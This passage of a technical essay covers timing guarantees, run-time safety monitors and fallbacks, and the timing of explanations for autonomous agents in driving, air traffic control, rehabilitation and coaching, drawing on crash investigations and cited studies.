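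The processor now has no time to spare. If sensing took 4.5 milliseconds instead of 4, the total would rise to 1.05 and the device would start missing deadlines. An explanation could cause such a slowdown because the server limits the explanation's running time but not its memory use, so it can, for instance, push the sensing data out of the cache. In Que and colleagues' tests, heavy memory use by other cores raised the typical time of one step from 52.5 to 65.1 milliseconds. The developer should therefore time the sensing task while explanations are running and leave some processor time free.

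### From single tasks to the whole chain

Even if every task meets its deadline, the agent may still respond too late. In the rehabilitation device, a reading passes from sensing to planning and then to the cues. At each task, the data may wait up to one interval for the next run to begin and another for that run to finish. The whole chain can therefore take up to twice the sum of the intervals, 2 × (10 + 100 + 50), or 320 milliseconds. At 60 degrees per second, the knee bends about another 19 degrees in that time.

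If the cues use the readings directly instead of waiting for a new plan, the limit falls to 120 milliseconds, or about 7 degrees. Neither path is fast enough for a spasm, which left the device only 35 milliseconds to respond. A spasm check inside the sensing task would respond within 20 milliseconds if sensing and the check together still took no more than 4 milliseconds.

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available driving models on a full-size vehicle. They reject a model if its network alone runs too slowly, but they never accept one just because its network is fast enough, since the complete path from the camera image to the finished plan can take longer.

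When Huang and colleagues timed the complete path, the two models with the highest benchmark scores failed, and neither could complete a trip when it controlled the vehicle. But the researchers use the 95th-percentile time, so one plan in 20 from an accepted model could still be late.

Adding up the worst case for every step can be too pessimistic, since the steps are rarely all slow at once. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) measures delays over the whole chain, because a later step can use the time an earlier one saved. This uses the hardware better, but the developer can no longer check each step on its own.

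### Agents that exchange messages

Messages add delays that processor scheduling cannot control. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports timings for a small vehicle that receives its commands over Wi-Fi from a separate computer. A command typically took 3.4 milliseconds to arrive, but 5% took at least 65.6 milliseconds. The Wi-Fi link, not the computing, caused the slowest responses.

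In their telerehabilitation study, Calvaresi and colleagues argue that scheduling, messaging and negotiation must all respect deadlines, because if any one of them doesn't, the whole group loses the guarantee. In their proposed negotiation method, an agent runs the scheduling test before it offers to take on a task, and the test includes the tasks it has already offered to do. Suppose a sensor uses 0.4 of its processor and receives two requests that would each need 0.3. It can offer to do both, because the total would be 1. It must then refuse a third request, even if nobody has accepted the first two offers yet.

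In 2017, Calvaresi and colleagues reviewed the schedulers of ten common agent platforms, the ready-made software developers use to build groups of agents. The ten included JADE, Jason and Jadex. Two left scheduling to the developer, and the other eight ignored deadlines. JADE, for example, finishes one activity before it starts the next, so a long calculation can delay an urgent one. Several platforms also run on the Java virtual machine, whose timing is too unpredictable for strict guarantees. In 2021, largely the same researchers still listed no platform as ready for real-time use.

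The 2021 study by Calvaresi and colleagues also compared schedulers in simulation, using ten agents and 810 configurations. Every workload passed the scheduling test, so the processors had enough time for the work. EDF with constant bandwidth servers missed no deadlines. Round robin, in which tasks take turns, also missed none when the tasks were regular and the processors were at most half used. When they were at least 80% used, round robin missed up to 53% of deadlines, and first come, first served missed up to 73%. With irregular tasks, both missed more than 95% in the worst cases. A lightly loaded prototype may therefore meet all its deadlines even if its scheduler would miss many under heavier load.

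*Real-Time Compliant Stream Processing Agents for Physical Rehabilitation* (Calvaresi and Calbimonte, 2020) simulates a physiotherapist following the session of a patient who wears five sensors. With first come, first served scheduling and a standard negotiation method, the chest sensor missed 8% of its deadlines and the left arm sensor missed 52%. With earliest deadline first (EDF) scheduling, constant bandwidth servers and a stricter negotiation method, even a sensor whose processor was fully used missed none, although its response times varied considerably.

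The drawback was that some sensors rejected tasks, and two accepted only half of those requested. A rejection is easier to handle than late data because it comes before the work begins. But the developer still has to decide whether the exercise can go ahead without that sensor's readings.

The absence of missed deadlines in the simulations mainly confirms the theory, because both simulations assumed the conditions it requires. The 2021 study assumed that tasks never fail and that every message takes the same time. Calvaresi and Calbimonte assumed message delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds, but delays on the small vehicle's Wi-Fi link fell outside that range at least 5% of the time. They also built a working version of their software, but it used general-purpose tools, and they measured how much data it could process rather than whether it met deadlines.

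### What a timing proof leaves out

A timing proof shows when a decision will come but not whether it will be right. The software in the Tempe crash could have been proven to meet its deadlines and still made the same wrong predictions. Its one-second pause before braking would also have been consistent with such a proof, because the pause lasted as long as Uber intended.

The proof also holds only for the load the developer assumed. Suppose an air traffic control agent compares every pair of aircraft in its sector. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and 40 make 780. If the developer measured the worst-case execution time with 20 aircraft, and a storm diverts 20 more into the sector, the task could take about four times as long. Under EDF, such an overload can make one task after another miss its deadline, including tasks unrelated to the extra traffic.

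Giving the comparison task its own constant bandwidth server would protect the other tasks, but the comparisons would still be late. Capping the number of aircraft would keep the comparisons on time, but the agent would then ignore any aircraft beyond the cap. The developer has to choose what the agent does when it reaches the limit, and in air traffic control the agent can't ignore an aircraft.

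## Preparing for events nobody foresaw

When traffic or any other condition goes beyond what the developer assumed, the agent needs a safe action to take. How to prepare for this depends on the kind of surprise.

### Three kinds of surprise

Some events are surprising only in their timing. A developer knows that pedestrians step out from behind vans and that patients have spasms, but not when either will next happen. An agent deals with such events through a time budget for the worst case and a reactive layer that never waits for the planner.

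Other events take the agent outside its operating domain. Snow may fall on a car approved for dry roads, or a storm may send 40 aircraft into a sector planned for 20. The developer can't predict everything that will happen there but can usually define the boundary by things that can be measured, such as road grip, visibility or the number of aircraft. A run-time monitor can compare these measurements with the approved limits and start the fallback. It has to do this before a limit is reached, because a car that needs good grip to pull over must begin before the road freezes.

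Developers can't foresee every event and write a response to it. In San Francisco in October 2023, for example, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which ran her over, stopped and then dragged her along the road. But developers can restrict outcomes without listing every cause. A rule that the car must always be able to stop before whatever is ahead applies whether the obstacle is a fallen tree, a sofa or an escaped horse.

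### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance enforces rules of this kind while the agent is working. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, in which a complex controller may act only while a simple one could still keep the system safe. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on critical systems and for updating control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It works in five steps:

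1. The complex controller, such as a learned driving model, proposes an action. Nobody has to prove that its proposals are safe.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach by the next check if it carried out the action.
3. The monitor tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state. The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region.
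4. If the predicted state is inside the region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once, while it can still recover.
5. The monitor returns control to the complex controller after the system has settled.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to offer the same functions. A car's simple controller may only be able to brake in its lane. Such a controller can't complete a trip, but its program is short enough for a developer to verify.

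There is also a statistical argument for the design, which Rushby sets out for aircraft in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. If the complex controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor and its fallback contain a fault, the expected failure rate of the whole system is about one in 10 million hours. Testing alone could hardly demonstrate such a low rate, but developers can examine a simple monitor closely enough to be confident that it has no faults. That confidence must also cover the monitor's rules and its information about the surroundings, which are harder to examine than its code.

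Most monitors for driving also cover only the near future. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they mainly check for collisions and departures from the drivable area, not whether the car can still complete its journey. A car could therefore pass every check while entering a long tunnel with a nearly empty battery.

### When to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor takes 0.3 seconds to check and switch to the fallback, which then slows the car at 4 metres per second squared. The car covers 3 metres during the delay and 12.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must start the check at least 15.5 metres from the obstacle.

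But the complex controller is still driving during those 0.3 seconds. If it can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the car could be travelling at 10.6 metres per second when the brakes come on. It would cover 3.1 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch while at least 17.1 metres are free.

In general, for speed v, delay t, acceleration a and braking rate b, the distance needed is:

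d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b)

These are the terms that describe the rear car in the RSS formula for following distance. Changing one value at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Situation | Free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 0.3 s delay, 4 m/s² braking, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² | 17.1 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 29.0 m |
| Slippery road that limits braking to 2 m/s² | 31.2 m |
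| Speed of 15 m/s | 35.0 m |

If the monitor assumes a dry road when the road is slippery, it switches to the simple controller 14 metres too late. If it always assumes a slippery road, the simple controller will interrupt many safe journeys.

A formula is enough for braking in a straight line, but the recoverable region for a car that also steers, or for a robot with several joints, has a complicated shape. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) distinguishes fixed regions calculated beforehand, proofs produced on demand, and analytical approximations, which reduce the test to a formula worked out in advance. With all three, reducing needless caution takes more computing time. The worst-case execution time of a test that runs during operation also counts toward the 0.3 seconds.

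The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as 17.2 metres were free, the complex controller might accelerate and trigger the fallback again, and the car would lurch as control passed back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stabilise under the simple controller before switching back. Its rule is based on average dwell time, so an occasional quick switch is allowed as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

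No switching rule helps if the car is already outside the recoverable region when the obstacle appears. If someone steps out 12 metres ahead, the car in the example will still be moving at about 5 metres per second when it reaches them, even if it doesn't accelerate. So the monitor must also enforce the lower speed that the time budget sets for passing parked vans.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

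The distance check works only for obstacles that the perception software reports. A learned system may miss an object unlike those in its training data, or label it wrongly with high confidence. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag such cases to the monitor.

Rushby suggests training a second system to build a compact description of the training data, then measuring how far each new input lies from it. Another check is whether the labels change smoothly over time. If an object's label switches from stop sign to birdcage for one image and then back, something is probably wrong. The Tempe software, which kept changing its label for the woman, would have failed that check. Rushby had no evidence at the time that the approach would work.

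Later tests suggest that detectors work much better on very strange input than on slightly strange input. In 2023, the OpenOOD project compared detectors on large collections of photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, a detector called ASH rated the unfamiliar one as stranger about 96% of the time when that picture came from a very different collection, and about 78% of the time when it showed a new kind of object that resembled the known ones. Guessing would give 50%. Newer detectors may do better, but the second kind of picture is probably closer to what a car will meet, since a person lying in the road appears in an otherwise ordinary street.

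False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. At ten images a second, the other 5% would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would cut this to four or five an hour if the errors were independent. But consecutive images look alike, so errors tend to come in runs, and waiting for the extra images leaves the agent less time to act.

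Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because dangerous surprises are rare. If one occurs every 1,000 hours and the detector catches all of them but also raises one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. If the car braked hard at every alarm, the cars behind would sometimes hit it, so Rushby calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance. Uber's one-second pause before braking was meant to avoid the same problem.

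A developer can reduce the harm from a false alarm by making the first response mild. On an unfamiliar image, a self-driving car might slow down a little and leave a larger gap, braking hard only for an obstacle that its sensors have measured. A coaching agent could respond to a puzzling message by asking whether the user is safe, which does almost no harm if the alarm was false.

### Computing advice in advance

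ACAS X, the aircraft system that looks up its advice in a stored table, shows how far a developer can prepare for surprises in a narrow task. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), predicts straight flight paths and assumes that pilots will respond in a standard way after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS advised one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, which was following it.

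*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces the single prediction with probabilities. The designers divide encounters into up to 10 million states, defined by the aircraft's positions and speeds. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state after every possible advisory. They also assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

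A program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. In one state, doing nothing leads to a near collision 60% of the time, for an expected penalty of 600. An advisory to climb reduces the chance to 10%, for a total expected penalty of 110, so the table entry is "climb". In another state, the chance is 0.5% without an advisory and zero with one. The expected penalty is 5 points for doing nothing and 10 for the advisory, so the system issues no advisory. The program uses these results to calculate the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it has filled the table.

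The whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the table occupied about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the encounter and its advice once a second. In a simplified version of the table, the best action in the last five seconds was to issue no new advisory, presumably because a pilot could no longer respond in time.

### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

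Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved the conditions under which following an advisory prevents a near collision, which they define as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the RSS proof. Their main assumptions were:

- There is only one other aircraft, and it keeps climbing or descending at a constant rate.
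- The horizontal speed and direction of each aircraft relative to the other stay the same.
- The pilot starts to follow the advisory within a set time, such as five seconds, and changes the climb rate at least as quickly as the specification requires.

The proof covers only the conditions, so they also checked the table against them. They tested a development version of the table at its 648 billion stored combinations of values. The check took a computer cluster about eight days and assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion cases with no earlier advisory, the table's advice broke the conditions even though another advisory would have satisfied them.

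Many of those cases were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how they assumed the pilot would respond. These cases make up at most 0.14% of the table, but that share is not the probability of an accident, since some combinations hardly ever occur and the conditions are stricter than necessary.

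In one remaining case, the aircraft were 1,500 feet apart and closing at 90 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X was descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and the other was 300 feet above it and descending faster. The table advised maintaining the descent. Even the strongest later advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet a minute, could not have prevented a near collision, but an early climb would have. The researchers gave such cases to the designers to use in tests.

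They call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X also calculates advice for values between the stored points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the proofs beyond an aircraft flying at constant velocity. It treats an encounter as a game between two pilots whose actions may interfere with each other, which is closer to what happened over Überlingen.

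### The fallback has an operating domain too

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed. But according to NTSB (2026), TCAS doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 1,100 feet while climbing or below 900 feet while descending. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and the airliner's crew received only a traffic alert, about 20 seconds before the collision.

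The limits exist because an instruction to descend is dangerous near the ground and aircraft around airports routinely fly close together. Still, all 12 pilots in a NASA study thought the limits should change. Better position data would also have helped. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that a system able to receive the positions other aircraft broadcast could have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. An investigator estimated that ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, could more than halve the risk of a near collision even with the present limits, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts*.

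Developers who rely on a fallback should check that it works in all the conditions where the agent operates. For example, a braking system that switches off below 10 km/h offers no protection in a car park.

### When stopping is not safe

Most fallbacks for cars end in a stop, preferably out of traffic. The robotaxi in the San Francisco crash, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, was carrying out such a fallback when it dragged the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

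| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian, in view of the robotaxi's cameras |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped with her underneath |
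| 1.83 | It began to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Immediate braking when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided the impact. The second movement, however, was a deliberate feature. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the type of collision determined whether the software kept the car still or pulled it over, and that a side impact led it to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), citing the consultancy Exponent's technical analysis, adds that the software also had the wrong locations for the pedestrian and the car.

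The car waited a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone under the car. A stationary robotaxi can block traffic and ambulances, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for that, but a few seconds of obstruction after a crash seems a minor drawback. R185's rule that a car must stay put after a crash would have forbidden the pull-over.

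Some Cruise staff described the crash as too unrealistic to plan for. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No driver would expect one in a lifetime, but a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 36.5 million miles a year. At that rate, the fleet could have one every three months to three years.

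The UN rules may leave some unsafe stops unreported. In an April 2026 comment on the draft that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the standards body SAE noted that manufacturers would not have to report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place.

An aircraft in flight can't stop. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, explain that aviation has relied on automation handing control to a person when it can no longer handle the situation. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Rushby points out that pilots are instructed to hold the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust steady when the speed sensors fail, and that automation could do this too. Rushby also warns that designers might use a mode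 like this as an excuse for not handling difficult cases, and that it could be dangerous if it came on by accident.

A small drone that stops by landing can be lost if its landing routine doesn't account for what is below. During a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in 2023, as many as 440 tried to make emergency landings in the river below, and almost 350 were lost in the water, according to TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*.

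A patient strapped into a rehabilitation device can't step away from it. If a knee-bending machine locks when a spasm begins, the muscle keeps pulling against a joint that can't move. If the motor releases completely, the leg may drop. A better fallback would let the knee yield slowly, with limited force, towards its last comfortable position. The developer has to choose a safe state for each exercise and posture, and the device needs enough stored energy to reach that state after a power cut.

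| Sector | Obvious fallback | How it can cause harm | Safer choice in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Pull over and stop | Someone is under or beside the car | Stay still until a person has checked |
| Air traffic control | Send no more instructions | The last instructions lead two aircraft together | Give instructions that keep them apart without a follow-up |
| Rehabilitation | Stop the motor | A standing patient falls, or a limb stays in a harmful position | Lower the patient, or let the limb yield slowly |
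| Coaching | Stop the conversation | A user in danger is left alone | Show a crisis line and bring in a person |

### Instructions that need no follow-up

Air traffic controllers use a method that handles many surprises without predicting them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic service, where trainees learn to aim for instructions that would keep the required separation between aircraft even if they never gave another one.

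Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000, and another aircraft will cross its path at 32,000. A controller could approve the whole climb and plan to turn one of them a minute later. But if the radio failed or an emergency elsewhere distracted the controller during that minute, the two could collide. NATS teaches controllers to approve a climb to 31,000 feet only. The climbing aircraft levels off there, the required 1,000 feet below the other, and the controller approves the rest of the climb once they have passed.

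The collision in Washington shows how easily a follow-up can fail. About 20 seconds beforehand, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. Homendy (2026) recounts in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the words "pass behind that" never reached the crew because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. The controller was handling 12 aircraft. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events.

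ACAS X follows a different principle. It may give advice that is safe only if it corrects that advice later. This is reasonable for a system that updates every second and advises the pilot directly, because stronger advice at the start would disturb many flights that were never in danger. An agent that instructs a whole sector by radio is in the controller's position, so it should follow the controller's rule.

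The rule also relaxes the agent's deadlines. If a sudden increase in traffic slows the agent's calculations, aircraft that already have safe instructions stay apart while it catches up, though they lose some time and fuel. This protection lasts only while the situation stays within what the instructions allowed for. An aircraft that misses its assigned height or enters the sector unexpectedly creates a new hard deadline.

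Agents in the other sectors can work similarly. A car can store a stopping manoeuvre with every new plan and carry it out if the next plan doesn't arrive. A rehabilitation device can send its motor commands for movements that end in a supported position unless another command follows. In coaching, a message promising that a member of staff will be in touch is safe only if that happens, so it should also give a crisis line number.

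### When the monitor has the wrong information

Every check described so far depends on knowing what is around the agent. A monitor can allow for small errors by adding a margin. If the measured distance to an obstacle may be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor in the braking example can switch at 19.1 metres instead of 17.1. But no margin helps when the obstacle is missing from the data.

At Tempe, a monitor that relied on the main software's predictions would have detected no problem until the last moments, because those predictions did not show the woman crossing. Rushby says that monitors checking basic safety rules would surely have prevented that crash and two fatal Tesla crashes. This is plausible for Tempe, since the radar detected her early enough, but the monitor would have had to keep its own record of her positions regardless of how the main software labelled her. Rushby accepts that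 a monitor needs a sound assessment of the situation, and suggests that it could use the same sensors with simpler processing.

Using two separate systems helps less if they fail in the same conditions. Suppose each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If one in ten of the first detector's misses happens in glare that also blinds the second, both miss the same pedestrian at least one time in 10,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components are prone to such shared faults, which is a reason to combine different methods or different sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner.

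A monitor can't catch a mistake in the rules it enforces either. The Cruise car pulled over because its software's rules called for it after a side impact, so a monitor checking the car against those rules would have allowed it. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have needed a separate rule about people the sensors lose track of. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't "forget" a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away only because its sensors have lost track of her.

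The robotaxi finally stopped because a check detected that a wheel was slipping and that the car was not moving as commanded. The check did not involve recognising the pedestrian, but without it the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Simple comparisons between a command and its physical effect can reveal problems that nobody has described. In a rehabilitation device, the equivalent sign is a motor needing more force than usual to move a limb. Such signs often appear only after harm has begun, so the agent should respond immediately, without first finding the cause.

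## Deciding who needs an explanation, and when

After the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the remote staff needed to learn within seconds that she might be under the car. Investigators needed the whole sequence of events, but they had weeks to study it. No single explanation could have served both groups, so a developer has to decide in advance who will receive an explanation and when.

### Starting from the recipient's decision

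The choice can follow the same pattern as the time budget for a hazard:

1. List everyone who may need an explanation.
2. Write down the decision each person has to make with it.
3. Find how long each person has, from when the agent can give its reason to the last moment when the decision still makes a difference.
4. Subtract the time the agent needs to produce the explanation and the time the person needs to act on it. What remains limits its length.
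5. Choose an explanation before, during or after the action, or none.

People speak at about 2.5 words a second, so a two-second window holds five words, such as "Cyclist ahead, I am braking". If the listener also needs a second to react, only two words fit, which is enough for a warning but hardly enough for a reason.

| Recipient | Decision | Time available | Suitable moment |
|---|---|---|---|
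| Driver who may have to take over | Whether to steer or brake | Seconds | Before the handover, in a few words |
| Passenger | Usually none, sometimes whether to end the trip | Seconds to minutes | Before a manoeuvre that could startle, or after an emergency stop |
| Air traffic controller | Whether to accept, change or reject an instruction | About 25 seconds after an alert in the earlier example | With the advice, and more on request |
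| Patient | How to do the next repetition | A few seconds | After the movement, with a cue during it if needed |
| Therapist | Whether to change the programme | Hours or days | After the session |
| Coaching user in danger | Whether to call for help | Minutes at most | With the crisis line, in one sentence |
| Investigator | What caused an accident | Weeks or months | Afterwards, from records made at the time |

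One event can require several explanations. A rehabilitation device that yields to a spasm has no time to explain beforehand, but it can give the patient a reason before the next repetition and show the therapist that evening how many spasms occurred.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) sorts explanations for automated cars by time scale, from milliseconds for a sudden obstacle to years after a trip. The millisecond figure can only refer to how soon a signal starts, because nobody can understand a reason that fast.

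Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. The researchers argue that only an accurate log of the car's actions and explanations could help investigators find the cause. The Cruise crash suggests that such a log is not enough. The software had wrongly recorded a side impact, so an accurate explanation of its decision to pull over would have repeated the mistake. The log also needs to include the sensor data, even for actions that the agent didn't explain to anyone at the time.

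### EASA's objectives

EASA's concept paper makes the developer responsible for deciding when the user gets an explanation. Under objective EXP-15, applicants "should define the timing when the explainability will be available to the end user". They have to consider how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation would affect the operation. The objective sets no limit in seconds, so an assessor would have to judge the developer's reasoning.

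Related objectives cover how much to explain. EXP-13 makes the level of detail depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. The guidance favours a concise explanation in urgent situations, because a long one is useless if the user can't absorb it. EXP-16 requires the system to give an explanation, or more detail, when the user asks for it. A developer could meet both objectives by showing a short reason at once and a fuller one when the user presses a button. An air traffic controller might first see "Turn left, crossing traffic" and then, on request, the predicted paths of both aircraft.

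The guidance recommends informing people before any action that affects the rest of the operation or could startle the user. If an AI system can lower an aircraft's landing gear, for example, the crew should know before it does so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. But when time is critical, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation. The user then has to rely on their training in how the system works, which the guidance calls latent explainability. Pilots already do this with collision-avoidance systems, which tell them to climb without giving a reason.

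This exception makes sense for explanations of why the software acted, but would be dangerous if a developer applied it to warnings. A person who has to act in two seconds doesn't need to know why the software chose a manoeuvre, but may well need to know where the danger is. A separate objective, EXP-19, requires timely information about unsafe operating conditions so that users can take corrective action.

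### Before or after a car acts

The driving experiments mostly favour explaining beforehand. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people four simulator drives each. The car drove itself throughout and did something unexpected three times per drive, such as pulling over for a police vehicle. In one drive it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, in another within a second afterwards, and in a third not at all. In the fourth, it explained what it planned to do and asked for permission seven seconds later.

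People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained its actions beforehand. But when Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for explanations given before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking permission didn't increase trust ratings either, and people judged the car less intelligent when it asked than when it announced its plans. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ clearly between the four drives.

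Each drive had its own set of events, so part of the difference may come from the events rather than the timing. The experiment also measured attitudes and didn't require anyone to take control, so it can't show whether an early explanation helps a driver make a better decision.

An earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues in 2015 did measure driving. Before the car braked by itself to avoid an obstacle, it told the driver what it was doing ("how"), the reason ("why"), or both. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that giving both led to the safest driving but also the greatest mental workload. Du and colleagues add that drivers felt best about the car when it gave only the reason, and drove least safely when it described only the action. A developer who chose the explanation drivers liked best would not have chosen the safest one.

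An agent doesn't always need to give a reason for its actions. *What and When to Explain?* tested displays in vehicles on the road, shown either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing passengers what the car had detected improved their trust and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display did not explain why the car acted. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that passengers in a road study preferred explanations in risky traffic to a continuous stream. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) scores the need for an explanation from 0 to 1 at each moment of a drive.

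### When silence is better

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, tested whether a car should sometimes say nothing. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers while watching the road, doing a phone task with regular breaks, or watching a video. One version of the car's voice announced every event immediately. The other followed fixed rules that took account of the event and the passenger's activity, and spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent. After each event, passengers rated the car's behaviour from 1 to 7:

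| Event and passenger activity | Choice under the adapted rules | Interruption: always immediate / adapted | Usefulness: always immediate / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task | Immediate | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Later arrival time, phone task | Delayed | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
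| Blocked drop-off point, video | Delayed | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Silent | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Delaying the messages worked best, making them less disruptive with no significant loss of usefulness, because a later arrival time is still worth knowing 20 seconds afterwards. Omitting the messages also reduced interruption, but passengers found this less useful, even when they could see the pedestrian for themselves. Some had relied on the message to confirm that the car had detected the pedestrian. A small icon might confirm this without interrupting, although the study did not test one.

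Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for the car that always spoke and 4.96 for the adapted version. But the more people trusted automated cars before the study, the more they favoured the adapted version, with a correlation of 0.79 for how appropriate they found its behaviour. A company that tuned its system on people who already trust automated cars could end up with a car that seems worryingly quiet to everyone else.

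Small differences in these ratings deserve caution. The emergency-vehicle message and its timing were the same in both versions, yet passengers rated the message as more interrupting in the otherwise quieter version.

The benefit of explanations is less certain for drivers who have to respond. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator study with 64 participants in which a display with explanations did not significantly reduce the time people took to regain control.

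### Calculating the moment

Several researchers have tried to let the agent decide when to explain. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) builds on a loop in which the system monitors its own behaviour and decides whether someone needs an explanation. The decision can depend on how rare the situation is and how often the person has seen it before. If an explanation is needed, the system traces the events that led to its action and presents them in a suitable form.

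To trace those events, the system needs a model of its own behaviour. Schwammberger and Klös propose to derive it from a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. Engineers may already have used this automaton to prove the system safe. Each transition has a condition and an action, so the condition can serve as the reason for the action. In their example, a car gives up trying to enter a crossing if another car has an equal or higher priority. An engineer would see the two priority values. For a passenger, the developer would hide the numbers and might add a plain statement such as "Another car has priority". The paper describes the process but does not include an implementation.

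Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, calculate more precisely when to explain. Their example is an automated car that is about to turn left at a green light but stops for an emergency vehicle. The passenger may ignore or forget an explanation that comes before they know about the turn. If it comes too late, they have already started looking around for the reason, which also takes effort.

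They estimate the probability that the passenger looks around with a model of attention that Wickens and colleagues developed for pilots:

P(attention) = salience − effort + expectancy × value

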